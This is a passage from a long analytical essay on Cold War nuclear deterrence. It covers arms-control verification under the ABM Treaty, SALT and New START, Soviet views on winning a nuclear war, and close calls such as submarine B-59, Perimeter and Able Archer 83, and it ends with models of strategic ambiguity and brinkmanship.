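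Moscow was divided too. In *On Libya Antimissile defense*, Timerbaev (2023) recalls working on the question as a young Soviet diplomat, when the leadership's position was "defense is good, offense is evil". His superior in the foreign ministry thought that an effective defence of the whole country was practically impossible and that trying to build one would only provoke the Americans into adding missiles. When the ministry asked for a review, Aleksandr Shchukin, one of the main thinkers behind the Soviet defensive system, summoned Timerbaev to the Kremlin several times and asked him how anyone could forbid defence. Yet in March 1966, over a year before Glassboro, Moscow had told Dobrynin to sound out the Americans about limiting defensive and offensive weapons together. The American official who heard the proposal was unenthusiastic about combining them. Each government had therefore suggested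 much the same deal and failed to recognise it when the other suggested it.

The Soviet-led invasion of Czechoslovakia delayed negotiations until late 1969. They produced the ABM Treaty in May 1972, which allowed each side two defensive sites with at most 100 interceptors per site. A 1974 protocol cut this to one site. An agreement accompanying the treaty froze the number of offensive missile launchers for five years.

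By signing, each government publicly accepted that its cities would remain exposed and could see that the other had done the same. But the treaty does not show whether Moscow thought defences were destabilising or merely ineffective, the distinction Rowen drew. Timerbaev's ministry thought they were both. According to *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009), the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev relied heavily for strategic advice on Mstislav Keldysh, the head of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, who opposed large spending on missile defence and favoured missiles more likely to survive an attack. So some influential people in Moscow reasoned much as McNamara did, but Shchukin's question suggests that others never saw anything wrong with defence in itself.

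### How the two sides made facts public

The two countries had been photographing each other from orbit since the early 1960s. Satellites could show silos, bomber bases and submarines under construction, so each government knew roughly how many launchers the other had. In the ABM Treaty, each side promised not to interfere with the other's "national technical means of verification", the diplomatic term for satellites and other remote sensors, and not to deliberately hide weapons from them. By signing, each government acknowledged that the other was counting its launchers and agreed to allow it.

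Officials in the same government did not always know the same facts. At the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), the American delegation and the Soviet military both knew things about Soviet forces that the Soviet diplomats did not. John Newhouse recounts in *Cold Dawn* (1973), his history of the talks, that a Soviet general asked an American delegate not to discuss Soviet weapons in front of the Soviet civilians, who were not supposed to know about them.

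A photograph of a silo does not show how many warheads the missile inside carries, so negotiators agreed on counting rules. Under SALT II, which the two sides signed in 1979 but never ratified, every missile of a type that had been tested with several warheads counted as carrying several. Such a rule gives both sides the same public figure, which may be higher or lower than the true one. New START, signed in 2010, counted the actual warheads on each deployed missile but counted every bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry. The two sides also had to settle which weapons to count. University of Virginia Press' *Nixon and Arms Control* notes that the first SALT discussions revealed wide differences over which weapons were "strategic". Moscow wanted to include American aircraft in Europe that could reach Soviet territory, and Washington did not.

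Data exchanges made each side declare its own numbers. Washington can count Moscow's missiles by satellite, but when Moscow declares them, it also knows exactly what Washington has been told. If the declaration and the photographs disagree, both sides know that the discrepancy needs explaining. New START required such exchanges twice a year, and Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?* also lists 18 on-site inspections a year and notifications of missile launches.

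An inspection came closest to the cook's announcement in the picnic example. Inspectors arrived at short notice and chose a missile, and their hosts let them count the objects on its front end. Both teams looked at the same missile and could see each other looking. The inspection showed only what that missile carried, but the hosts had a reason to declare the others honestly because they could not predict which one the inspectors would choose. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiators of New START, told the Council on Foreign Relations that the process left strategic deployments "laid bare to the other side".

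The hotline, which the two governments set up in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis, let them explain their intentions to each other. During the Six-Day War of June 1967, weeks before Glassboro, Johnson used it to tell Kosygin that American aircraft were flying to help a damaged American ship, the *Liberty*. Soviet forces might have seen the aircraft, but could not have seen why they were flying there. The message made Washington's explanation known to both leaders, though Kosygin still had to decide whether to believe it.

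These arrangements left out much that mattered for retaliation. The two sides did not exchange war plans. They also did not disclose where their submarines were at sea, because a submarine is hard to destroy only while its position is secret. TIME's *SMILES AND SUSPICION AT SALT* reported that American delegates at the opening of SALT wanted to persuade the Soviets that the United States sought only a retaliatory force. Photographs and warhead counts could not confirm that intention.

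### Did Soviet leaders think they could win?

Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian who had led a team of outside critics of the CIA's estimates, argued in "Why the Soviet Union Thinks It Could Fight and Win a Nuclear War" (*Commentary*, 1977) that Soviet leaders did not share the American view of nuclear war. Soviet military writers, he pointed out, still treated war as a continuation of politics and called for superior numbers, pre-emptive strikes on enemy forces and protection of the population. He added that a country that had lost some 20 million people in the Second World War and survived might judge "unacceptable damage" differently. Pipes concluded that Moscow rejected the idea of mutual suicide and believed that the better-prepared country could win and remain a viable society.

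Raymond Garthoff, a State Department official who had taken part in SALT, replied in *International Security* in 1978. He drew on the Soviet General Staff's confidential journal, in which officers acknowledged that either side could retaliate with devastating effect after a surprise attack. Garthoff argued that the manuals Pipes quoted were instructions for fighting if a war came, and that an army has to teach this even if its leaders expect a war to be a disaster. The two men disagreed about whether a government's preparations reveal its beliefs. Pipes thought that what a government built and trained for was better evidence than its statements about peace.

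Interviews with former Soviet officials later strongly supported Garthoff's side. John Hines, Ellis Mishulovich and John Shull collected them for a Pentagon study, *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (1995). Hines's doctoral thesis, *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (1995), compared Soviet testimony with declassified American intelligence estimates. Burr and Savranskaya summarise the Pentagon study's findings. In 1968 a Soviet Defence Ministry study showed that Moscow could not win a nuclear war even if it struck first. In a 1972 exercise, officers told the leadership that an American attack would kill 80 million Soviet citizens and destroy 85 per cent of industrial capacity. According to a general who was there, Brezhnev trembled when they asked him to push a button, and asked whether it was definitely an exercise.

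The interviews also weaken the case for inferring Soviet beliefs from Soviet weapons. Several officials said that the defence industry had delivered more missiles than the armed forces asked for, and that its managers resisted cuts because jobs were at stake. Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon official who had sponsored the study, was not entirely persuaded of this. Memories recorded years later are selective, and officials of a defeated state may want to appear sensible. But these men also admitted to plans for pre-emption, which makes it less likely that they were only trying to look good.

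The dispute among Americans matters because, although Soviet leaders knew that they could not win, an influential group in Washington did not know that they knew. Most of the former American officials interviewed in the 1990s, a group that included the former defense secretary James Schlesinger, agreed that Moscow had believed in deterrence and avoided risks. But in 1977 Washington was still arguing about this, so the later agreement could not guide policy.

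### The fear of a first strike

Virtually all the Soviet officials whom Hines and his colleagues interviewed thought that the United States was preparing to strike first. Part of their evidence came from satellite photographs of American missile silos. Satellites had made the silos common knowledge, but the two sides understood their purpose differently. American planners believed that they had hardened and dispersed the silos, while Soviet analysts saw weak covers and launchers grouped close together. The analysts concluded that missiles so easy to destroy could only be meant for a first strike, the inference Ellsberg had feared Moscow would draw from exposed missiles in Europe.

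American war plans would not have reassured the Soviets. The plan for 1962 assigned 1,043 aiming points, 706 of them in the Soviet Union. It and its successor both included the option of attacking first if intelligence showed that the other side was about to attack. Soviet commanders wanted the same option in the 1960s because they thought their forces too vulnerable to retaliate. Kosygin strongly opposed it and forbade discussion of it, but it remained available until Brezhnev renounced it in 1980. American officials came to play down the probability of Soviet pre-emption. The Pentagon study concluded that in a severe crisis the Americans might have taken a step that provoked the Soviets to strike first.

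Some attempts to make a threat clearer also made it more alarming. In April 1970, the chief Soviet negotiator at SALT, Vladimir Semenov, remarked that early-warning systems might let a country launch its missiles before an enemy struck their silos. This was useful for deterrence because it meant that an attack on Soviet silos would achieve nothing. His American counterpart, Gerard Smith, asked whether a government should launch on "possibly fallible" signals before it had any other evidence of an attack. The National Security Archive's *The "Launch on Warning" Question in the First Phase of SALT* documents the exchange.

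The two sides also differed over whether a nuclear war could stay small. In the 1970s, American planners developed limited strike options to keep escalation under control, but Soviet officers doubted that a nuclear war could stay limited for long. According to Burr and Savranskaya, Soviet leaders expected any use of nuclear weapons in Europe to grow into a full exchange and thought Western leaders expected the same, which made them more confident in deterrence. If so, the Pentagon's planning partly contradicted a belief about Washington that reassured Moscow. Schlesinger, who had promoted the limited options, thought that Soviet disbelief in them would itself deter Moscow.

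Brendan Green and Austin Long take the case against shared understanding further in *The MAD Who Wasn't There* (2017). They argue that in the later Cold War, which textbooks describe as a settled stalemate, Soviet leaders doubted that enough of their forces would survive an American attack. More accurate missiles threatened their silos, the US Navy was good at tracking their submarines, and a strike on command posts might prevent any order to retaliate. Moscow spent heavily on mobile missiles, protected command posts, and Perimeter, a system designed to pass on launch orders if the leadership was dead. Ordinary caution could explain some of this spending as well as fear does, but the spending and the interviews together make it hard to argue that Moscow was confident in its second-strike capability.

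Keir Lieber and Daryl Press questioned whether nuclear forces could always survive a first strike. In 2006 they modelled a surprise American attack on Russia's forces at peacetime readiness and found that it had a good chance of destroying every long-range nuclear weapon Russia had. Critics answered that no president would risk American cities on such a calculation, and that Russia would disperse its forces in a crisis.

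Both sides of this argument have a point, as a simple example shows. Suppose that a first strike has a 95 per cent chance of disarming the rival completely, and that the attacker would lose 1,000 if the rival retaliated. The expected loss from striking is then 50. A government that hoped to gain 10 from aggression would hold back. But a government that also expected to lose 1,000 if its rival struck first would have, on Ellsberg's simplified formula, a critical risk of only 5 per cent (50/1,000).

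The evidence therefore supports a narrow version of the claim that MAD rested on shared understanding. By about 1970 the leaders of both countries believed that they could not protect their cities, and both governments publicly accepted this in the ABM Treaty. But they did not share a doctrine of restraint. Both kept plans to destroy the other's forces, and Soviet officials did not trust the American assurance that a country that held back would be safe. Deterrence held anyway, which suggests that it could work without agreement on doctrine. But peace may have survived partly by luck, so this does not show that the lack of trusted assurance was harmless.

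### What New START's end has made harder to know

The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, and New START became the main source of shared facts about the two arsenals. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Its transparency measures broke down well before its limits expired. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation, and Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reports that Russia also halted the required data exchanges. The United States withheld its own data in response. Both governments said they would keep to the numerical limits.

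American officials were already unsure whether Russia was keeping to the limit on deployed warheads. In the 2024 compliance report, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, they wrote that Russia was "probably close" to the limit for much of the year and "may have exceeded" it by a small number for part of the year. Regular declarations and inspections would have given them a Russian figure and a way to check it.

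In September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's limits for another year, without verification. President Trump said the proposal sounded like a good idea, but his government never formally replied, and he wanted any new treaty to include China. New START expired on 5 February 2026. No treaty now obliges either country to declare its strategic forces or admit inspectors to count warheads. The treaty had also renewed the promise not to interfere with the satellites that monitored these forces, and that promise lapsed with it.

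Satellites still show silos, bombers and submarines in port, but the number of warheads on each missile is much harder to know. Both countries have warheads in storage and could load some onto existing missiles without building anything visible to satellites. This hardly affects either country's ability to destroy the other, since each has roughly 1,700 warheads deployed on strategic weapons. The extra warheads matter more for fears of a first strike, because they can be aimed at silos, and planners who cannot count them have a reason to assume the highest possible number.

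Washington and Moscow still have some channels of communication. On the day the treaty expired, they agreed to restore a high-level military dialogue suspended since 2021. In TASS's *Russia, US should maintain exchange of ICBM launch notifications* (2026), the Russian military analyst Igor Korotchenko urged both sides to keep announcing missile tests so that early-warning crews would not mistake a test for an attack. A separate 1988 agreement also requires such announcements, and Moscow said in 2023 that it would continue to observe it.

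Talks on a new treaty had not begun by the autumn. In August, a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that there was no dialogue between the two countries on the subject (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). In late September, the Kremlin's spokesman said that negotiations should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026).

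On 19 November, Trump, Putin and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes that they set no timetable. The three leaders repeated the 1985 statement by Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". According to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), their declaration contained no steps towards limiting arsenals. That morning, Trump had told Fox News that a country needs only about ten nuclear weapons, but that he would find it hard to make deep cuts to the American arsenal.

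## What happened when capabilities were hidden or signals misread?

Satellites and inspections showed each government much of the other's arsenal, but some weapons stayed secret and both sides misunderstood some of what they saw. A weapon cannot deter an adversary who doesn't know it exists, a warning has no effect if the other side misses it, and a harmless act can be dangerous if it looks like preparation for an attack. All three problems arose during the Cold War, although historians disagree about how close any of them came to causing a nuclear war.

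### Hidden weapons around Cuba

In October 1962 American aircraft photographed the medium-range missiles that the Soviet Union was installing in Cuba. The photographs did not reveal that Soviet forces on the island also had nearly a hundred nuclear warheads for short-range weapons. American analysts spotted a launcher for one of these weapons, but it could also fire conventional rockets. American commanders were preparing an invasion at the time, and the warheads could have devastated the invading army. McNamara learned about the warheads only in 1992, at a conference in Havana.

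The Soviet warheads in Cuba did nothing to deter an American invasion, because the Americans did not know about them. Soviet records leave little doubt that the warheads were there. President Kennedy held back for other reasons, including the fear that Moscow would retaliate against Berlin. Moscow had ordered its commander in Cuba not to use nuclear weapons without permission, but there was probably no technical lock to stop him. Nobody can know whether Soviet troops would have obeyed the order while an American army was coming ashore.

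The Americans also did not know that four Soviet submarines, which had left port on 1 October, each carried a nuclear torpedo (National Security Archive, 2022). On 27 October American destroyers found one of them, B-59, and dropped practice depth charges, small explosives that the navy used as a signal to surface. Washington had issued a notice explaining the signal, but it appears never to have reached the submarines. *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Burr and Blanton, 2002) describes how the navy forced another submarine to the surface four days later, still without knowing about its nuclear torpedo.

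The best-known account of what happened on B-59 comes from Vadim Orlov, who led its radio-intercept unit. In Mozgovoi's *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (2002), Orlov recalls that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, lost his temper and shouted "We will die, but we will sink them all". Savitsky then controlled himself, consulted two other officers, and decided to surface. One of the two was Vasily Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade. Thomas Blanton, the director of the National Security Archive, gave reporters the "sound bite" that "a guy named Arkhipov saved the world" when the story became widely known at a conference in Havana in 2002 (Lawrence Journal-World, *Papers*).

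According to evidence that the Archive published twenty years later, the worst moment came after the submarine had surfaced. Arkhipov told a Moscow conference in 1997 that aircraft flew 20 to 30 metres above the conning tower, shone searchlights and fired more than 300 shells past the boat. Ryurik Ketov, who commanded one of the other submarines, said in 2012 that Savitsky thought war had begun, ordered an urgent dive and called for the nuclear torpedo. A signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway, so Savitsky could not get below quickly. Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling, not attacking, and called Savitsky back, and the order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

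American ships' logs confirm the encounter and the practice depth charges. The evidence for the torpedo order is much weaker. Savitsky had died by 1997, and neither Orlov nor Ketov witnessed the exchange on the conning tower. Arkhipov did, but he said nothing about his own part in it, and he used the word "nuclear" only when citing the headline of a newspaper article he was criticizing. He said that a captain in Savitsky's position could have dived by instinct, after which nobody would have asked whether the aircraft had been firing at the submarine or around it. The commanders' draft report of December 1962 mentions no incident on B-59. It is reasonably clear that Savitsky briefly believed he was under attack, but much less clear how close he came to firing.

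The Americans' ignorance of the torpedo mattered even if Savitsky never gave the order, because a destroyer captain who knew about it would have had a strong reason to keep his distance and to avoid firing past the submarine at night.

### Why build a secret retaliation system?

In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), the Soviet Union has built a machine that will wipe out life on Earth if anyone attacks, but has not yet announced it. An American general who has never heard of the machine launches an attack. Dr. Strangelove, the president's scientific adviser, points out that a doomsday machine is useless if its owner keeps it secret.

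Some twenty years later the Soviet Union put a less extreme system, Perimeter, into service. According to former Soviet officers, whose accounts David Hoffman drew on in *The Dead Hand* (2009), leaders could switch it on during a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and it lost contact with the military leadership, a small crew in a deep bunker would gain the authority to launch. The crew would fire command rockets that broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles as they flew across the country. Moscow did not announce the system. It became widely known in the West only in 1993, after the Soviet Union had dissolved, when the American analyst Bruce Blair wrote about it.

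Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who had worked on Perimeter, explained that its purpose was partly to restrain Soviet leaders. Suppose a warning system reports incoming missiles and the leaders have a few minutes to decide. If they wait, they may die in a real attack before they can order retaliation, but if they launch on a false alarm, they start a nuclear war by mistake. With Perimeter, they could switch the system on and wait, confident that the country could still retaliate if they were killed. Only Soviet leaders needed to know about Perimeter for it to restrain them in this way.

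This explains why Moscow might want such a system, but not why it kept the system secret. An announcement would not have made Soviet leaders less confident in Perimeter, and it would have told Washington that killing them would not prevent retaliation. Soviet planners had reason to worry about such an attack. They may have feared that publicity would help the Americans disable the command rockets, but this is a guess, because the documents remain closed. Yarynich's explanation is plausible, but it rests on the memories of a few insiders, who have also disagreed about how much of the system was automatic.

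### The secret alert of October 1969

A government can also reveal too little when it is trying to send a message. In October 1969 President Nixon secretly ordered American nuclear forces onto alert. Sagan and Suri, in *The Madman Nuclear Alert*, argue that he wanted to convince Moscow and Hanoi that he would do whatever was necessary to end the Vietnam War. The alert was based on what Nixon called his "madman theory", the idea that a threat no sensible leader would carry out might still be credible from a leader who did not seem sensible.

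The alert had to be visible to Soviet intelligence but not to the American public, and Nixon kept its purpose from most of the people carrying it out. Even the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff did not know what it was for, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery*. Officials resisted some of the president's orders and only partly carried out others, while commanders expanded some measures to suit their own organisations. As Sagan and Suri point out, many details therefore reflected the interests of the armed forces as much as Nixon's strategy. Soviet analysts who detected every aircraft would still have had trouble telling which movements were meant as a signal.

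There is little sign that the alert worked. Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, met Nixon while it was under way and does not seem to have mentioned it. The United States went on fighting in Vietnam until 1973. Moscow may have missed the alert, noticed it without connecting it to Vietnam, or understood it without believing the threat. Historians cannot tell which from American sources, because it depends on what Soviet leaders thought.

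Even State Department historians with full access to the classified record could not say definitively why Nixon ordered the alert. Another theory is that he wanted to discourage the Soviet Union from attacking China, after the two countries fought on their border earlier that year. Soviet officers working from radar tracks and intercepted messages had less evidence than the historians, and could hardly have been sure of his purpose.

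Two years earlier, when American aircraft flew to help the *Liberty*, Johnson had used the hotline to tell Kosygin why. Nixon sent no explanation with his alert, and Soviet leaders could not tell what he wanted them to do. He did not know whether they had even noticed it. The alert's vagueness made it useless, and could have made it dangerous if Soviet leaders had mistaken it for preparation for a first strike.

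### False warnings and Able Archer

On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a large number of missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, decided at once that the alarm was false. In the popular version, which The Conversation's *How the world reached the brink of nuclear war* repeats, he broke the rules by not informing his superiors and so prevented a panicked response. But according to the historian Simon Miles (2020), in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, the General Staff in Moscow immediately accepted Petrov's judgement.

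The incident looks more dangerous if Petrov told nobody, because then a single person's decision prevented a possible disaster. If the General Staff knew and agreed, there was at least one further check. Miles argues that commanders who really expected an American attack would have challenged Petrov, since people tend to accept evidence that fits their fears. That inference is reasonable, but the officers might also have doubted the satellites because the system was only a year old.

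Six weeks later NATO held Able Archer 83, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff rehearsed the decisions and messages needed to use nuclear weapons. Relations were unusually bad that year. Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner in September, killing 269 people, and the United States was about to place new missiles in West Germany. The exercise had also changed, with new message formats and simulated moves through each stage of alert, according to a British intelligence report published by the National Security Archive (2025). The British report dates the exercise to 2 to 11 November, but Unredacted's *War Scare* (2017) rejects those dates, citing an American air force report written after the exercise. Miles dates the nuclear phase to 7 to 11 November.

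Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, said that Moscow feared the exercise might conceal a real attack. The KGB was then developing a project called RYaN to detect preparations for a nuclear strike. Its proposed indicators included full car parks at government buildings, large blood drives, the evacuation of museums and the mass slaughter of livestock. Many of these things happen for harmless reasons, so watching for them could easily produce false alarms.

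American intelligence agencies concluded in 1984 that Soviet leaders did not perceive a genuine danger of imminent conflict. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers, disagreed in *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), which drew on hundreds of documents and more than 75 interviews with American and British officials. The board reported that Soviet forces had taken steps previously seen only in real crises, including putting air forces in East Germany and Poland on heightened alert. It concluded that the United States might inadvertently have placed its relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger".

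It mainly criticized how the agencies had reasoned. They had picked the most likely explanation, that Moscow was feigning fear for propaganda, and explained away the evidence against it. The Board wanted analysts to consider both how likely each explanation was and how much harm would follow from wrongly rejecting it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an analyst is 80 per cent sure the fear is propaganda. If dismissing a real fear would do 1,000 units of harm and taking propaganda seriously would do 50, the expected harm is 200 from dismissing the fear and 40 from taking it seriously. Taking it seriously is therefore better, even though the fear is probably not real.

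The Board also warned analysts not to assume that Soviet leaders knew, as Americans did, that the United States had peaceful intentions. President Reagan himself seems to have been unsure whether they knew. His national security adviser later recalled that Reagan thought the Soviets were either strangely paranoid or faking their fear, and saw no reason to act on it in either case. But a week after the exercise, Reagan wrote in his diary that the Soviets were so afraid of attack that "we ought to tell them" nobody intended one.

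Miles argues that the scare is largely a myth. Most accounts of it depend on Gordievsky, whose books and interviews are versions of a single recollection, and the telegram he said he had seen has never turned up in the archives. RYaN was still a research project in 1983. Its designers did not settle the final list of 292 indicators until 1986, and Soviet-bloc intelligence officers doubted that computers could do the job. No Soviet leader would have started a war on the basis of such a system.

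Miles's evidence from the Warsaw Pact's own records is harder to dismiss. East German officers knew the exercise's script in advance and reported that it did not reflect NATO's real view of the world. Soviet officers listened to NATO's nuclear communications every hour and believed they would recognise a real order to fire. The Politburo, which would have had to approve a pre-emptive strike, met on 15 and 24 November and spent most of its time on domestic matters. The Soviet alert ended on 9 November, which by his account was the day the exercise began simulating the use of nuclear weapons. A government that feared a surprise attack under cover of the exercise would hardly have ended its alert then.

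These sources also show where some of Moscow's reassurance came from. The Americans had kept Reagan and other senior figures out of the exercise to make it look less threatening. An East German spy at NATO headquarters could also report that there were no preparations for war, and Soviet listening posts could confirm it. Washington could not count on Moscow having this private knowledge, because it did not know how much the other side could hear and see.

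American records have since made the military alert look more serious. Leonard Perroots, an air force intelligence chief in Europe during the exercise, wrote in 1989 that a Soviet air army had made "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". The State Department published his memorandum in February 2021 but later removed it from its official history, and the National Security Archive republished it in November 2025. In its reply to Perroots, which was also among the removed pages, the CIA called the alert "a worrisome episode" and accepted that another officer in his position might have recommended a matching American alert. Miles (2021) restated his view in *The Mythical War Scare of 1983* a few weeks after the memorandum first appeared.

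Miles's evidence makes it unlikely that the Politburo feared an attack or considered a pre-emptive strike. It is weaker evidence about the commanders who put nuclear-armed aircraft on alert. Soviet archives are mostly closed, and officials who deny having been afraid may be protecting their reputations, just as Gordievsky may have exaggerated to improve his. American assessments are not decisive evidence of Soviet beliefs either. They differed widely and changed over time, as the official history's editors noted in a passage that the National Security Archive has preserved.

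The greatest danger may have been in how the Americans responded to the Soviet alert. Perroots saw the alert and advised against raising the alert level of American forces. If he had advised raising it, Soviet commanders would have seen real American preparations during an exercise about nuclear war, and each side could have responded to the other's precautions by taking more of its own. Schelling described this spiral between two calm governments with imperfect warning systems. The Board judged that the officers in charge had acted correctly, but from instinct, because nobody had told them what the Soviet activity might mean.

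False warnings continued after the Cold War. On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a rocket to study the northern lights. Russian radar crews saw a trajectory that resembled that of a missile fired from an American submarine. Norway had notified Russia weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the crews. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase, which allowed him to communicate with his commanders about a launch. The radars soon showed that the rocket was not heading for Russia. Some analysts think later accounts exaggerate the danger, since relations were good and a first strike was unlikely to consist of a single rocket. The incident still shows that notifying a government is not enough if the notice does not reach the officers watching the radar screens.

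### What can peace tell us about the risk of war?

None of these incidents led to a nuclear war, which could mean that deterrence was robust, or that it was fragile and the two sides were lucky. The political scientist Scott Sagan has called this the "catch 22 of close calls", a phrase the Hudson Institute also uses in a discussion of accidental war. A false alarm that ends safely may show that the safeguards work, or that the system keeps producing errors, one of which may eventually get past them.

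A simple calculation shows how little the absence of war can settle. If the chance of nuclear war is *r* in every year, the chance of *n* peaceful years is

(1 − *r*)ⁿ.

If the yearly risk of nuclear war is 0.1 per cent, the chance of going 40 years without one is 96 per cent. The chance falls to 67 per cent if the yearly risk is 1 per cent, 45 per cent if it is 2 per cent, and 13 per cent if it is 5 per cent. Forty years without nuclear war are therefore good evidence against a yearly risk of 5 per cent or more, but they don't help much in choosing among the lower figures. Someone who began by thinking that 0.1 and 2 per cent were equally likely should end up only about 68 per cent confident in the lower one. Yet over the next 40 years, a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent implies a 4 per cent chance of nuclear war, while a yearly risk of 2 per cent implies a chance of about 55 per cent.

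Historians also face a selection problem. A full nuclear war might have left few people able to study its causes, so historians of deterrence will usually be looking back on peace, however great the risk of war was.

We can learn more from what stopped each close call than from the mere fact that peace held. Some of the safeguards were deliberate. Moscow had forbidden its commander in Cuba to use nuclear weapons without permission, and in 1983 any pre-emptive strike required the Politburo's approval. These rules are reasons to think that the system was fairly robust. Other safeguards were accidents that nobody could rely on happening again. Arkhipov, the chief of staff of a brigade of four submarines, happened to be on B-59, and if the later account is right, a blocked stairway gave him time to speak to the captain.

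Deterrence also works better on some people than on others. Kennedy and Khrushchev both had strong reasons to avoid a nuclear war and looked for a way out of the crisis. Savitsky, according to Ketov, thought the war had already started. The threat of retaliation gives a leader a reason not to start a war, but it is much less likely to restrain a captain who believes the other side has already started one and that he is about to die. The evidence that deterrence is robust comes mainly from leaders' decisions, while the evidence that luck prevented war comes mainly from events further down the chain of command.

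The number of close calls is not a reliable measure of the danger either. The count may be too high, because dramatic stories spread and later authors cite one another. Miles points out that with so few cases, reinterpreting one can change the overall assessment. The count may also be too low. The submarine commanders tried to suppress the story of B-59 for almost 40 years, and many Soviet records that might reveal similar incidents are still closed.

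## Does an unclear threshold strengthen or weaken a threat?

Governments sometimes leave their threats vague on purpose, a practice known as strategic ambiguity. They hope that a rival who does not know exactly what would provoke them will avoid anything that might. But the rival may instead assume that anything not clearly forbidden is allowed. Both have happened, and the outcome depends partly on what is unclear.

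### Four things that can be unclear

In August 2012 President Obama said that his red line on Syria was seeing "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized", and that this would change his calculus. A Syrian commander could not tell how many weapons made a whole bunch or what Obama would do in response, so both the threshold and the response were unclear. Reports of small chemical attacks followed, but outsiders struggled to confirm them, so for months it was also unclear whether Syria had used chemical weapons. Only the capability to respond was beyond doubt, because American missiles could reach Damascus. After a much larger attack killed hundreds of people in August 2013, Obama prepared air strikes, asked Congress to approve them, and then accepted a deal under which Syria gave up its declared stockpile.

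Uncertainty about the response does not by itself strengthen a threat. *Why the United States Should Not Use Nuclear Threats* (Sagan, 2000) rejects the common belief that deterrence needs uncertainty. A vague threat, like a clear one, deters only if the attacker expects retaliation severe and likely enough to outweigh the gain from attacking.

Doubt about capability can protect a weak state that bluffs, but it can also expose a strong one whose rival underestimates it.

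Doubt about whether the act occurred, or who committed it, almost always helps the violator. Sagan gives the examples of a biological attack disguised as a natural outbreak and an attacker who frames an enemy so that the United States will punish that enemy. Punishing the wrong party also weakens assurance. Suppose an attacker gains 10 if it goes unpunished and suffers a net loss of 50 if the defender retaliates. The threat then deters if the chance of retaliation is above 10/60, or about 17 per cent. If the defender's errors give even an innocent party a 10 per cent chance of punishment, holding back costs 5 on average, and the chance of retaliation after a real attack must exceed 15/60, or 25 per cent.

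Doubt about the threshold can strengthen or weaken a threat. Most of the debate about strategic ambiguity concerns doubt about where the threshold is and about what the response to crossing it would be.

### Threats that leave something to chance

A leader who would never choose nuclear war can still threaten to run a risk of it. Schelling called this "The Threat That Leaves Something to Chance", the title of a chapter in his book. For example, a president might send ships or troops into a confrontation that could lead to war even if he wanted to avoid it.

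History News Network illustrates the idea with two people bound together at the edge of a cliff. Both will go free once one gives in, and the other will win a prize. Neither would believe the other's threat to jump, but one can dance closer and closer to the edge, and the other may give in because the risk of slipping is real.

An invented example shows why this can work. Suppose the defender would lose 20 by giving way and each side would lose 1,000 in a war. The defender would never choose war to avoid losing 20, but it might accept a 1 per cent risk of war, which is an average loss of 10. A challenger who stands to gain only 5 by pressing on should then back down, because it faces the same average loss of 10. The defender has replaced a threat of certain war, which nobody would believe, with a threat of a small risk of war, which it has a reason to carry out.

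The political scientist Robert Powell built formal models of this reasoning, known as brinkmanship. His *Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information* (1988) treats a crisis as a sequence of moves in which neither state knows the other's resolve, meaning how much risk it would accept to get its way. According to *Deterrence theory*, Powell also showed that threats to raise the risk of war can deter without requiring anyone to act irrationally later. These threats depend on uncertainty about the response, because nobody would take a step that was certain to lead to war.

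The balance of military strength played almost no part in these early models. Powell (2015), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power*, added a trade-off that leaders have faced in real crises, in which using more force improves the chance of winning but raises the risk of nuclear war. In this model, a challenger uses less force when the defender is likely to be the more resolute side.

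A risk of disaster frightens the defender too. Schram (2025), in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, models a conventional war that may turn nuclear by accident at any moment. Evenly matched armies fight for longer, so they face this danger for longer. If *w* is the defender's chance of winning, *n* measures how accident-prone the situation is, and *α* measures how quickly conventional wars end, the chance of a nuclear exchange is

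*n*/(*n* + *α*/(*w*(1 − *w*))).

With *n* and *α* both set to 1, the nuclear risk is 20 per cent when the sides are equal and about 8 per cent when the defender has a 90 per cent chance of winning. A weak defender that builds up its chance of winning from 20 to 50 per cent raises the nuclear risk from 14 to 20 per cent. The extra risk makes a challenge less attractive, but it also gives the defender more reason to concede if the challenge comes. Schram therefore finds that, because of nuclear weapons, a defender may need larger conventional forces to remain willing to fight. He also suggests that fear of a long conflict may help explain why the Soviet Union crushed the Hungarian uprising of 1956 so quickly.

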